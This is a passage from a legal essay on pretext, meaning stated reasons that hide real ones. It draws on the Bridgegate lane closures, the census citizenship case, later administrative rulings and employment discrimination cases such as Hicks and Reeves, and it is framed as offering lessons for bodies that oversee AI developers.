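# Stated reasons and real reasons: what the law of pretext offers the oversight of AI

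## What a duty to give reasons is, and what makes a reason a pretext

In law, a pretext is a reason someone gives to hide the real one. Disputes about pretext arise wherever people with power over others have to explain how they used it, as agencies do when they issue rules, employers when they dismiss workers, and directors when they run companies for shareholders. These disputes have also begun to arise for the boards, committees and public agencies that oversee AI developers.

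The 2013 lane closures at the George Washington Bridge are a clear example of a pretext. For years, three of the bridge's toll lanes had served local drivers from Fort Lee, New Jersey, during the morning rush. That September, officials tied to Chris Christie, then the state's governor, cut the three lanes to one. They told staff at the Port Authority, which runs the bridge, that the change was for a traffic study. In fact, as Howe recounts in *Opinion analysis*, the officials wanted to punish Fort Lee's mayor for declining to endorse Christie for re-election. The change gridlocked the streets around the bridge for four days. Engineers did collect traffic data, but the officials had no plans to use it.

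### Justification, motive and statement

The lane closure had a possible justification, a motive and a public explanation, all distinct. A wish to learn how traffic behaves with fewer reserved lanes might have justified the change. The officials' motive was political payback. They told the public it was a "traffic study". Everyday English uses the word "reason" for all three, and arguments about pretext often go wrong because of this. One side shows that good grounds for the decision exist, the other shows that the decision-maker did not care about those grounds, and both think they have settled the argument.

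A stated reason is a pretext when it deliberately misrepresents the motive for a decision, whether or not the decision was a good one. A person who misreports a motive in good faith is not giving a pretext, and psychologists have run experiments on whether people know their own reasons at all.

In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), the legal theorist Frederick Schauer separates a judge's motive from the written justification, drawing on the Legal Realists, a school of American legal thinkers. On the Realist account, a judge sees the right outcome almost instantly and then looks for rules and precedents to support it. Judges sometimes say that a judgment "will not write", meaning that they favoured a result but could not find a respectable argument for it. Schauer takes this as a sign that even quite conventional judges often start from the result, and he concludes that many judicial opinions,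 perhaps most, are not fully candid. Whether that makes them pretexts depends on what readers take an opinion to be. An opinion deceives nobody if lawyers read it as the best legal case for the outcome, but it will often mislead them if they read it as an account of how the judge got there.

### Four levels of duty

Lying about one's reasons is not generally illegal. Two of the officials behind the lane closure, Bridget Kelly and William Baroni, were convicted of federal fraud, but the US Supreme Court unanimously threw out the convictions in 2020. The justices did not doubt the motive, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the officials acted "for a political reason". The Brennan Center quotes her words in a piece complaining that the Court had widened the right to lie. But the fraud statutes cover schemes to obtain money or property, and the officials wanted neither. Howe reports that the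 Court called their conduct an abuse of power and still refused to let federal prosecutors use fraud law to police the integrity of state and local policymaking.

A false reason has legal consequences only where some rule requires the decision-maker to give a reason, and those consequences depend largely on what kind of reason the rule requires. The possible duties fall into four levels.

1. No duty. An American jury announces its verdict and goes home without explaining it.
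2. A duty to state some reason. A licensing office that must tick one of five grounds on its refusal letters has complied once it ticks a box.
3. A duty to state an adequate reason. A US federal agency that issues a rule must show "a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".
4. A duty to state the real reason. A dismissed employee in Great Britain can complain to a tribunal that the employer's written reasons are untrue.

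With no duty to give reasons, the officials at the bridge could have moved the traffic cones without explanation. If they had only had to give some reason, the words "traffic study" would have been enough, and so would boilerplate, meaning standard wording that doesn't explain the particular decision. A duty to give an adequate reason would have been harder to meet, because it would have required a study design that made sense, but competent staff could have written one. Only a duty to give the real reason addresses what was wrong with the closure.

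Neither of the top two levels includes the other. If the officials had announced that they were closing the lanes to punish the mayor, they would have stated their real reason, but it would have been a terrible one. The opposite case comes from the defence's arguments in the bridge litigation, which SCOTUSblog summarised before the hearing. A deputy mayor orders pothole repairs to reward her boss's political base. If she says the road has potholes and needs mending, her reason is adequate and true of the road, but it is not why she ordered the repairs. A legislator who wants decisions to be both sound and honestly explained therefore has to require both.

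The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs court review of federal agencies, contains no express rule about motive, and American courts have disagreed about whether agencies must give their real reasons. According to *Can Agencies Lie?* (Thorlin, 2021), some courts have read the Act to require this, while others have accepted any sufficiently rational explanation, even when unspoken reasons looked more important. One federal appeals court held in 2014 that officials' private wish for a particular outcome would not invalidate a rule that had an objective explanation. Thorlin thinks the law tacitly allowed agencies to lie until a 2019 Supreme Court case about the census.

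Sincerity is a standard between giving an adequate reason and giving the real one. Micah Schwartzman argues in *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) that judges owe sincere public justifications for their decisions, and he separates sincerity from candour. In the ordinary sense of the words, a sincere speaker believes what she says, and a candid one also withholds nothing relevant. A judge could arguably be sincere in this sense by publishing an argument she thinks correct, even if something else first drew her to the result. The deputy mayor could be sincere about the potholes too. Sincerity is therefore easier to achieve than full disclosure of motive, but it protects less against people like her. Mathilde Cohen examines the same problem in *Sincerity and Reason-Giving: When May Legal Decision Makers Lie* (2010).

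### What reasons are for

Most powerful institutions in the United States have no duty to give reasons. Kochan (2026), in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*, lists Congress, the courts, juries and, for the most part, the President. Judges usually explain important rulings, but they do so by custom. Schauer points out that a trial would stall if the judge had to justify every "sustained" and "overruled", and that the Supreme Court could not explain why it declines each of the thousands of cases it turns away every year. Administrative agencies are the main exception because they must explain their actions, and Kochan notes that courts reject those actions most often because the reasons given are inadequate. Writers on the subject give four main justifications for imposing this duty, and these do not all call for the same level of duty.

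One argument for the duty is that giving reasons improves decisions. In a case brought by the Institute of Dental Surgery, the English judge Stephen Sedley said that it may "concentrate the decision-maker's mind on the right questions", as quoted in the New Law Journal. Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that officials who write down their reasons for classified national security decisions decide better and under more constraint, even though the public never sees those reasons. But an after-the-fact reason, one first given once the decision has been made, often in litigation, comes too late to improve it.

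Reasons also make review possible. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on the duty to give reasons in European Union law, describes the duty as a way for individuals to challenge decisions and for courts to review them. The article is about whether the duty still works when EU bodies use AI systems to help them decide, which is a separate problem from whether the people who oversee AI developers explain themselves honestly. An adequate reason is enough for a reviewer who wants to know only whether a decision can stand, but if the reviewer wants to know whether officials abused their power, a false reason is worse than none, because it directs attention to a decision that nobody made.

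A third purpose of giving reasons is to show respect for the people affected. Mashaw's *Reasoned Administration* (2007) treats reasons as an individual right in both American and European administrative law. In a passage that Kochan quotes, Mashaw writes that a person subject to unreasoned authority becomes "a mere object of the law or political power". A pretext seems unable to serve this purpose, because lying to people arguably shows them less respect than telling them nothing.

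The remaining purpose is public accountability. Schauer gives the most useful analysis of it in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and again in his book. He observes that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. If someone says she is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast, she implies that she will carry it whenever rain is forecast. A person who gives a reason therefore makes a commitment, much like a promise, and others may fairly expect her to follow the same reason next time unless she can point to a difference.

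Schauer's example of a broken commitment is *Shelley v. Kraemer*, the 1948 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce private agreements that kept Black buyers out of housing. The Court's reason was that court enforcement turns private discrimination into action by the state. That reason would also have applied to racial conditions in wills and to the use of trespass law to exclude people because of their race. The Court never extended it that far, and Schauer says that conduct of this kind suggests a court did not take its own reason very seriously.

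Outsiders cannot see a decision-maker's motive, but they can check for pretext by looking at whether the decision-maker behaves as the stated reason implies. Officials who wanted a traffic study, for example, would have wanted the data. This check is far from conclusive, because people also depart from sincere reasons when they are careless or change their minds.

The same commitment is also a drawback, because a body that gives a broad reason today binds itself in cases it cannot yet foresee. Schauer thinks this explains why even careful, diligent courts sometimes say as little as they can. Sedley pointed to other drawbacks, including the burden on decision-makers and the pressure on a group to look unanimous. Another objection is that a duty to give reasons discourages frank debate.

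*Reason-Giving in Court Practice* (Cohen 2012) offers small-scale evidence of how far reasons achieve these purposes in practice. In 2006 Cohen and a colleague watched ten days of deportation hearings in a French administrative court, and with another colleague she interviewed seven judges. Some judges saw their reasons as a way to respect the people before them and help them understand the decision, and some saw them as a way to avoid reversal by a higher court. Five judges mixed the two attitudes in different proportions, and the other two each professed only one. A revolutionary statute of 1790 had told French courts to set out "the reasons that determined the judge", which on its face is a duty to state the real reason. Two centuries later, some judges under a duty descended from it were writing largely for the appeal court. Seven interviews at one court cannot show how common this is,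 but they do show that a legislature can choose the purpose of a duty to give reasons without controlling what people use it for.

### Burdens, deference and mixed motives

Anyone who alleges pretext bears the burden of proof, which means they must bring evidence and will lose if they bring too little. Under burden shifting, once one side proves certain facts, the other side must answer with evidence of its own. If the mayor of Fort Lee had sued under such a procedure, he might have shown that he had refused the endorsement, that the closure began without notice on the first day of school, and that nobody used the data. The officials would then have had to produce evidence that the study was real.

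Deference, a court's practice of accepting a decision-maker's judgment within limits instead of substituting its own, makes pretext harder to expose. American courts give agencies a presumption of regularity, meaning they assume officials acted properly until someone gives them cause to doubt it. They also normally consider only the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. This is sensible for most disputes but works badly for pretext, because the people who invent a reason usually help to build the record. A record of the lane closure might have contained traffic counts and no mention of the mayor. Thorlin would have courts order the disclosure of further evidence once a challenger makes an initial showing of bad faith. He would also remove the presumption if an agency tried to reissue a rule that a court had struck down for pretext.

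Mixed motives are harder still. Imagine that one of the bridge officials had long been curious about the Fort Lee lanes and also wanted to hurt the mayor. If both motives led him to close the lanes, neither "traffic study" nor "revenge" alone is the real reason. One legal answer is to consider whether he would have closed the lanes without the unlawful motive, which is called the same-decision test. Another is to look for the dominant motive. British employment law makes a dismissal automatically unfair if whistleblowing was "the reason (or, if more than one, the principal reason)" for it.

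That wording comes from a statute at issue in a case that also raises the question of whose motive counts when an organisation decides. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019), a line manager responded to an employee's whistleblowing by inventing a record of poor performance. A second manager, who had no reason to doubt the record, believed it and dismissed her for poor performance. The court held that the hidden reason, her whistleblowing, was the reason for the dismissal, but stressed that the facts were extreme. A board that votes on the basis of what its chair or staff have told it could be in the second manager's position.

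### Three kinds of AI oversight body

Here, an oversight body is any board, committee, trust or public agency with power to review, block or set conditions on what an AI developer does. Some are part of a company or attached to one, like the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. Private review boards examine developers' systems or conduct from outside, usually under a contract or a licence. Public regulators are government agencies with statutory powers. Only public regulators fall squarely under the administrative law that Kochan and Thorlin describe. For the other two kinds, any duty to give reasons has to come from another source, such as a charter, a contract, company law or a statute written for the purpose.

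## Administrative law and the census citizenship question

American law on agencies that give false reasons comes mostly from one Supreme Court case, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship on the 2020 census. Five justices held that his stated reason was adequate, but in the same opinion a different group of five sent the decision back because they did not believe it was his real reason. The case therefore separates the duty to give an adequate reason from the duty to give the real one more clearly than most disputes do.

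### Older rules about reasons and motives

The ruling draws on four older Supreme Court cases. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during the company's reorganisation. The Commission said that judge-made rules about managers' duties required this, but the Court found that they did not. The Commission then argued that its own experience with such companies justified the order. The Court would not consider that argument, because the Commission had not relied on it when making the decision. Under the *Chenery* rule, courts judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time.

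*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) sets the standard those reasons must meet. The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The test courts apply, called arbitrary-and-capricious review, is deferential, but an agency fails it if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion. In *State Farm*, federal regulators had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because they expected carmakers to fit belts that people would simply detach. The regulators had never considered requiring airbags alone, and the Supreme Court ruled against them.

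*United States v. Morgan* (1941) protects officials from questions about how they made up their minds. The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for agents at the Kansas City stockyards, and a trial court let the agents' lawyers ask him how much of the evidence he had read and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said the questioning should never have happened. It compared the Secretary to a judge, whom nobody may cross-examine about a judgment.

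*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned an interstate highway through a park in Memphis. The Secretary of Transportation had approved the route without saying why. The government gave reasons only in affidavits prepared for the lawsuit, and the Court rejected those affidavits as after-the-fact. The Court restated the presumption of regularity but allowed judges to inquire into officials' thinking on a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

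*Chenery* requires an agency to disclose the grounds on which it acted, which seems to mean giving the real reason, but *Morgan* prevents almost everyone from checking whether it did. Courts mostly avoided this conflict by presuming that the disclosed grounds were the true ones. In the census case, the government's own papers made that presumption hard to maintain.

### The request that Ross asked for

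The census decides how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives, and the government uses its counts to distribute hundreds of billions of dollars, as the American Constitution Society's *Nonsensus* points out. Nearly every census from 1820 to 2000 asked at least some people about their citizenship or birthplace. The Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had long resisted going back to asking everyone because it feared that noncitizens would not respond and the count would be less accurate.

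In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced in a memo that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the question to get better data for enforcing the Voting Rights Act. The request made sense on its face. The Act bars states from drawing districts that dilute minority votes, and a court hearing a vote-dilution claim needs to know whether a minority group's adult citizens could form a majority in some district. The existing citizenship figures came from a survey of about 2.6% of households a year. They had wide margins of error, and the Census Bureau did not report them for individual census blocks, the small areas from which states build districts.

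Eighteen states, several cities and a number of advocacy groups sued. In June 2018 the government gave the trial court an administrative record that fitted Ross's account. Shortly afterwards, at the Justice Department's urging, Ross added a memo disclosing that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked the Justice Department whether it would make the request. The plaintiffs argued that the record must be incomplete. The judge agreed, and more than 12,000 pages of internal material were added. The judge also allowed evidence from outside the record, including testimony from officials, but the Supreme Court stopped the plaintiffs from questioning Ross.

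The new material showed that Ross wanted the question before any agency had requested it. He had started work on it about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record connected that early work with voting rights. In May 2017 he complained by email that his staff had done nothing about his "months old request". His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question, but thought his job was to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration courts office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, he asked staff whether Ross could add the question without a request.

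The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division became interested only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General directly, and its letter drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff and advisers. After sending the letter, the Justice Department turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data. Schauer argues that giving a reason commits a person to acting on it. If so, this refusal is the sort of clue to look for, because a department that badly wanted better data would presumably have wanted to hear how to get it.

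### An adequate reason that was not the real one

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the Court's opinion, and different justices joined different parts of it (Willamette Law Online, *Department of Commerce v. New York*, 2019).

| Holding | Justices who joined |
|---|---|
| At least some of the plaintiffs could sue | All nine |
| The Constitution allows a citizenship question on the census | Roberts, Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh |
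| Courts may review the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act | Roberts, Thomas, Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh |
| The decision was reasonable and complied with the Census Act | Roberts, Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh |
| The stated reason was contrived, so the decision had to go back | Roberts, Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan |

The dispute over whether the decision was reasonable was mainly about data. The Census Bureau wanted to take citizenship information from other agencies' files instead of asking people. Ross replied that those files had gaps for about 10% of the population. The Bureau would have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people without the question and 13.8 million with it. The Bureau thought its estimates would still produce better data overall, but it had not yet built the model to make them.

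The Bureau also predicted that the question would cut responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%. Ross thought the evidence inconclusive because it came from earlier questionnaires that were long and intrusive, which might have put people off for other reasons. Roberts held that Ross was entitled to choose between reasonable options under uncertainty. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for four justices, thought the question would make citizenship data less accurate, and he would have struck the decision down "whether pretextual or not".

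Roberts then took up pretext and first conceded most of the government's points. He accepted that agency heads come into office with preferences, sound out other agencies and ask lawyers to find a legal basis for what they want to do. A court may not reject a stated reason just because officials also had unstated ones, or because politics influenced them. Roberts found no single step in the process improper, but he concluded that the evidence as a whole showed "a significant mismatch" between the decision and the explanation. Ross's only stated reason, voting rights enforcement, "seems to have been contrived". Roberts wrote that agencies have to explain themselves so that courts and the public can scrutinise "genuine justifications for important decisions", and that accepting contrived ones would defeat this purpose.

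The rule is narrow because it applies only where the sole stated reason played no real part in the decision. An agency that has several motives and announces only the presentable one probably does not violate it. The Court never said what Ross's real reason was. The trial judge had found that he acted for reasons "unknown but unrelated to" the Voting Rights Act, and that the plaintiffs had not proved racial discrimination. A court can therefore find pretext without identifying the real reason, so plaintiffs have less to prove than it might seem.

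Roberts was the only justice who thought the reason both adequate and false. The four who joined him on pretext thought the decision failed the ordinary test anyway. Five justices therefore agreed that a false reason can invalidate an otherwise sound decision, but only Roberts needed that principle to reach his result.

### The objections of Thomas and Alito

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, dissented from the pretext holding in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). He wrote that the Court had never invalidated agency action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. None of the Administrative Procedure Act's six standards for judging agency action mentions pretext. Thomas thought that if pretext mattered at all, challengers should have to prove that the stated reason "did not factor at all" into the decision. In his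 view, the papers showed only that Ross might have had several reasons.

Thomas offered innocent explanations for the details too. The acting head of the Civil Rights Division had drafted the Justice Department's letter, and five other lawyers there had reviewed it. The department might have declined to meet the Census Bureau because it expected the Bureau to try to talk it out of the request. He argued that when two readings of the evidence are equally plausible, the presumption of regularity requires a court to choose the one that does not imply that an official acted in bad faith.

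I would be more persuaded by this if the two readings were equally plausible.

 

If voting rights had been among Ross's reasons from the start, he would presumably have told the man whose job was to find a rationale. Still, Ross may have come to believe the voting rights argument by the time he signed the memo. If so, he was sincere in Schwartzman's sense, even though the argument had not motivated his decision.

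Thomas also warned that a judge using the majority's method could have struck down the Federal Communications Commission's 2015 order, which reversed its earlier policy and brought broadband under stricter regulation. A dissenting commissioner had said that the commission changed its policy for only one reason, that President Obama had told it to. Thomas hoped that the ruling would be "a ticket good for this day and this train only", with no effect on later cases.

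Justice Samuel Alito argued that Congress had left the content of the census form entirely to the Secretary, so courts had no authority under the Act to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons". He feared that any of the country's roughly 1,000 district judges could now order Cabinet officers to answer questions about their motives.

### What the government did next

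The ruling left Ross free to try again with a better explanation, but he had almost no time. The Court ruled on 27 June 2019, and SCOTUSblog noted that day that the government had repeatedly told the justices it must finalise the form by the end of the month. On 2 July the Justice Department said printing would go ahead without the question. President Trump contradicted this on Twitter the next day, and government lawyers had to tell the courts they were looking for a way to add it. Trump told reporters that the government needed the question for drawing congressional districts, among other things, a different reason from the one his lawyers had been defending.

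The Justice Department then tried to replace its legal team, but the trial judge refused to release most of the lawyers because the department had given no reasons for the change. On 11 July Trump gave up on adding the question and instead ordered agencies to pass their existing citizenship records to the Commerce Department, which was close to what the Census Bureau had originally recommended.

### Second attempts in *Regents* and *Biden v. Texas*

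A year later the Court considered the Department of Homeland Security's 2017 decision to end DACA, a programme that protected people from deportation if they had come to the country as children. The department's memo rested on the view that the programme was unlawful. After a judge found this explanation too thin and asked for a fuller one, a new secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, stood by the decision and added policy reasons of her own.

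In *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), Roberts held for a majority of five that an agency in this position can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision, with new reasons and whatever procedure that requires. Nielsen had not made a new decision, so the Court disregarded her new reasons as after-the-fact. It then rejected the original memo, partly because the memo ignored how far people had come to rely on the programme. Kavanaugh objected that Nielsen's memo was an official statement by the responsible Cabinet member, not an argument that lawyers had invented for trial. Roberts answered that people can respond properly to an agency's reasons only if they hear them when the agency acts.

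*Biden v. Texas* (2022) arose from the Biden administration's effort to end a policy of returning some asylum seekers to Mexico while they waited for their hearings. A Texas judge struck down the first memo ending the policy as badly explained. The Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, withdrew that memo and ended the policy again in October 2021, with a much longer explanation. His opponents said he had never really reconsidered. Roberts, again writing for five justices, rejected this argument and accepted the second memo as a new decision.

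That narrows the census ruling in practice. Ross had been determined to add the question since his first days in office, and this was an important part of the evidence against him. After *Texas*, a prior preference proves little by itself, even if the official has already acted on it once. A challenger needs further evidence, such as the search in the census case for an agency willing to request the question.

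### Should courts police honesty?

Murray (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law*, argues that the census ruling was a mistake and that a rational explanation should be enough even when it hides the real one. He imagines the Federal Communications Commission banning shirtless men from television to please religious voters while giving sensible reasons about protecting children, and he would let the ban stand.

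Murray argues that courts review other decisions without asking about sincerity. An arrest is lawful if the officer had good grounds for it, whatever the officer's motive, and courts do not ask whether Congress believed the justification for a law. The comparison with Congress is weak, as Murray partly acknowledges, because Congress has no duty to explain itself and agencies do. He also thinks that giving reasons improves decisions even when the reasons are insincere, but Ross had already made his decision when his policy director was looking for a rationale.

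Murray is more convincing when he argues that the rule catches few pretexts. An agency can escape it by adding one reason it does believe, so the ruling encourages agencies to pad their explanations. He also suggests that a pretext may sometimes do good, since a dull technical explanation can cause less partisan anger than admitting that the President wanted something done.

He would instead treat pretext only as evidence, an approach he borrows from employment discrimination law. A false reason would help challengers obtain internal documents and prove a forbidden motive such as racial bias, but it would not invalidate a decision by itself. The census plaintiffs would probably have lost under this approach, because the trial judge did not find enough evidence of discrimination. It would also let an official safely lie to conceal a motive that was lawful but embarrassing, or one that nobody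 managed to identify.

Other writers want courts to do more. Flesch (2022) presents the ruling as a first step against "regulatory dishonesty", and Thorlin's proposals for wider disclosure would extend the ruling. Business lawyers also saw a practical use for it. The National Law Review's *Going Beyond* told regulated companies that they may be able to get a court to look outside the record if they can show bad faith.

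The hardest problem for this side is the remedy. The Court held only that Ross had to explain the citizenship question honestly, not that the question was unlawful. Murray points out that an agency in this position can offer another pretext, and that Roberts gave lower courts no guidance on how to review the second explanation. Officials who have lost once also know to keep evidence of their real reasons out of their emails.

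The older cases partly support this worry. After *Chenery*, the Commission issued the same order again, relying on its experience, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. But sending a decision back can also end it. The highway never went through Overton Park, DACA outlasted the administration that tried to abolish it, and the government ran out of time to add the citizenship question to the census. These outcomes owed much to delay, which gave opponents time to organise or a new government time to arrive. A remand is therefore a much more serious threat to an agency with a deadline than to one that can wait.

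### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Judges have often doubted the government's reasons during Trump's second term. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted 68 cases by 20 November 2025 in which courts found government action arbitrary and capricious, up from 52 in mid-September. It also counted more than 60 in which courts distrusted what the government had told them. One judge called the administrative record before him "a sham". These figures measure lower courts' distrust of the government, not how often the census ruling decided a case.

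In many of the rulings that Just Security lists under pretext and retaliation, the false reason served as evidence of an unlawful motive, which is close to the role Murray proposed for pretext. For example, a court found the government's freeze on Harvard's funding both retaliatory and pretextual. Other findings look more like the census case. One court found that the health department had "invented" two pretexts for new conditions on grants, and another found that the Department of Homeland Security had given pretextual reasons for ending protections for people from Nepal, Honduras and Nicaragua. In 2026 courts also applied these rules to the Pentagon's blacklisting of the AI developer Anthropic.

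A court can strike down an agency's action even when the agency's stated reason is honest. In December 2025, a federal court in Massachusetts struck down an Interior Department order that suspended wind energy development to carry out a presidential memo. According to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Strikes Down Interior Order Suspending Wind Energy Development* (2025), the court reaffirmed that agencies acting on a president's instructions remain subject to review under the Administrative Procedure Act unless another statute prevents it.

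Another statute did prevent it in *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), a Supreme Court case about Temporary Protected Status, which lets people from countries struck by war or disaster live and work in the United States. The Secretary of Homeland Security had ended the status for Syria and Haiti after officially reviewing conditions there. The plaintiffs argued that the decisions were "preordained", because the administration had ended the status for all 13 countries that came up for renewal, and that her consultation with the State Department about Syria had consisted of a terse email and a brief reply.

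In an ordinary case under the Administrative Procedure Act, this would have been useful evidence of pretext. But the programme's own statute rules out "judicial review of any determination" about a country's status, and six justices held that this blocked every claim not based on the Constitution. The Haitian plaintiffs also claimed that the decision was unconstitutional because it was racially motivated, but their evidence that it was preordained counted against them on that claim. Alito, writing for the majority, reasoned that general hostility to the programme was a strong race-neutral explanation.

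In *Sanitized and Unreviewable*, Guttentag (2026) calls the ruling a blow to judicial review and accuses the Court of whitewashing the President's racialised statements. Alito answered the danger of abuse by saying that Congress could step in, for instance through its control of the department's budget. Congress can thus exempt a whole class of decisions from the census rule with one sentence in a statute, and a person harmed by a false reason then has no remedy in court without a constitutional claim.

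## Employment law and the worker who disputes the reason for dismissal

Employment in the United States is usually "at will", which means an employer can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, and for any reason the law doesn't forbid, however unfair. The forbidden reasons include race, age and certain kinds of whistleblowing. An employer normally has to explain a dismissal only after the worker has sued. These lawsuits are so common that courts have developed detailed rules for deciding whether a stated reason is the real one.

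### Roger Reeves and the time sheets

Roger Reeves worked for 40 years at Sanderson Plumbing Products, a manufacturer of toilet seats, and supervised a production line in its Hinge Room. In October 1995, when he was 57, the company fired him. Over the next two years it gave his job to three men in their thirties, one after another. The Department of Justice's brief supporting Reeves in the Supreme Court case, *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.*, sets out the trial evidence.

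The company said it had fired Reeves for "shoddy record keeping". It said his errors had led it to pay people for time they had not worked and to leave latecomers undisciplined. Most of the alleged errors concerned workers whose time sheets recorded a 7 a.m. arrival for a shift that began at 7. The company argued that nobody who clocked in at 7 could have reached their station on time, so Reeves should have marked them late.

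Reeves and another supervisor replied that the time clock often failed to read people's cards. When that happened, supervisors checked who was at their stations and wrote in 7 a.m. by hand. Powe Chesnut, the manager who had ordered the audit of the time sheets, agreed that supervisors did this. He also admitted that Reeves's timekeeping had never led to a union grievance and that the company had never calculated how much the supposed errors had cost it.

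Reeves testified that Chesnut gave him a narrower reason on the day of the firing: the company had paid one worker for two days she missed. Reeves had been in hospital on both days. Chesnut, who was married to the company's president, had also told Reeves that he was "too damn old" for the job and must have come over on the Mayflower.

The company also had evidence in its favor. It had fired Reeves's own manager, who was 45, because of the same audit. Two of the people behind the decision to fire Reeves were over 50, as were 20 of the company's managers.

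The jury believed Reeves and awarded him $35,000, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out the verdict in 1999. Although the court accepted that a reasonable jury could have found the company's explanation false, it required more evidence that the company fired him because of his age.

### Who must prove what

Courts usually analyse such cases with a three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer and then joined a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. When he later applied for a new job there, the company rejected him and cited the protest. The Supreme Court accepted this as a lawful reason but said that Green must have a chance to show it was a pretext, for example by proving that the company had taken back white workers who had done something similar.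 When the case returned to the trial court, Green failed to prove pretext.

1. The employee must show facts that would suggest discrimination if nobody explained them. Reeves showed that he was over 40 and so protected by the age discrimination statute, that he was qualified, that the company fired him, and that it replaced him with younger men. Lawyers call this a prima facie case.
2. The employer must then produce evidence of a lawful reason. It doesn't have to persuade anyone that this was the real reason. Sanderson met this burden by pointing to the time sheets.
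3. The employee must prove that the stated reason was a pretext and that the employer in fact discriminated.

"Burden shifting" is therefore a slightly misleading name. The employer must produce evidence at the second step, but the employee has the burden of persuading the judge or jury throughout. The second step still matters because an employer that says nothing will lose once the employee has proved the first step. In effect, American law requires the employer to state a reason, but only during the lawsuit. Under the *Chenery* rule, a court would disregard an explanation that an agency first gave at that stage.

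### What a false reason proves

Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a halfway house run by Missouri's prison department, had a satisfactory record until new managers arrived in 1984. Within months they suspended, reprimanded, demoted and fired him, citing rule violations and a threat he had made to his supervisor during an argument. The trial judge did not believe those reasons. Hicks was the only supervisor they had punished for his subordinates' violations, colleagues had got away with worse, and his supervisor had started the argument to provoke him into making a threat.

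In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a judge or jury who disbelieves an employer's stated reason for a dismissal may conclude that the employer discriminated, but doesn't have to. The trial judge thought Hicks had proved "the existence of a crusade to terminate him", but not that the crusade was about race rather than personal dislike, so Hicks lost.

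Justice David Souter objected in dissent that employees would now have to disprove reasons their employers had never offered. He also thought the rule would force some employers to lie, because an employer with no honest defence would lose if it stayed silent at the second step but might win at the third if it gave a false reason. Justice Antonin Scalia, for the majority, admitted that the rule could reward perjury but said many procedural rules did the same. He wrote that Title VII, the 1964 statute against employment discrimination, "is not a cause of action for perjury".

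Scalia's reading follows from Title VII, which bans discrimination but contains no general rule against giving false reasons. The census case came out differently because agencies have a separate duty to explain their actions. Murray wants courts to apply the *Hicks* approach to agencies.

*Hicks* left lower courts unsure whether an employee could ever prove discrimination just by showing that the employer's stated reason was false. Scalia wrote in one place that this could be enough and in others that the employee must prove both falsity and discrimination. Several appeals courts, including the Fifth Circuit in Reeves's case, took the stricter view, known as "pretext plus", and demanded further evidence of bias.

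The Supreme Court unanimously rejected "pretext plus" in June 2000 and reinstated Reeves's verdict. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave two reasons for letting a jury infer discrimination from a false explanation. First, a jury in any kind of case may treat a party's dishonesty about an important fact as a sign of guilt. Second, the employer knows better than anyone why it acted, so if its explanation is false, discrimination may well be the most likely explanation left.

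O'Connor allowed for exceptions, saying that an employer should still win if the evidence conclusively shows some other lawful reason for the dismissal, or if the employee has cast only weak doubt on the employer's explanation and there is plenty of independent evidence that nobody discriminated. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that she expected such cases to be uncommon.

The UNC School of Government thought that *Reeves* had lowered the bar for employees. The law firm Littler was more cautious in *Supreme Court of the United States Clarifies Standards for Summary Judgments*, saying the effect would depend on which rule each appeals court had followed before. Some judges were slow to notice the change. In *Palasota v. Haggar Clothing Co.* (2003), the Fifth Circuit restored a jury verdict that had awarded a salesman $842,218.96 in back pay for age discrimination. The trial judge had set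 the verdict aside, relying on a case older than *Reeves*.

### Evidence that usually shows pretext

Employees rarely have a memo that admits the real reason, so they rely on circumstantial evidence. Four kinds come up again and again.

- The employer changes its explanation. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), the Fourth Circuit revived a Hispanic applicant's claim because Sears had given different reasons at different times for not hiring him. The court said this was evidence of pretext in itself.
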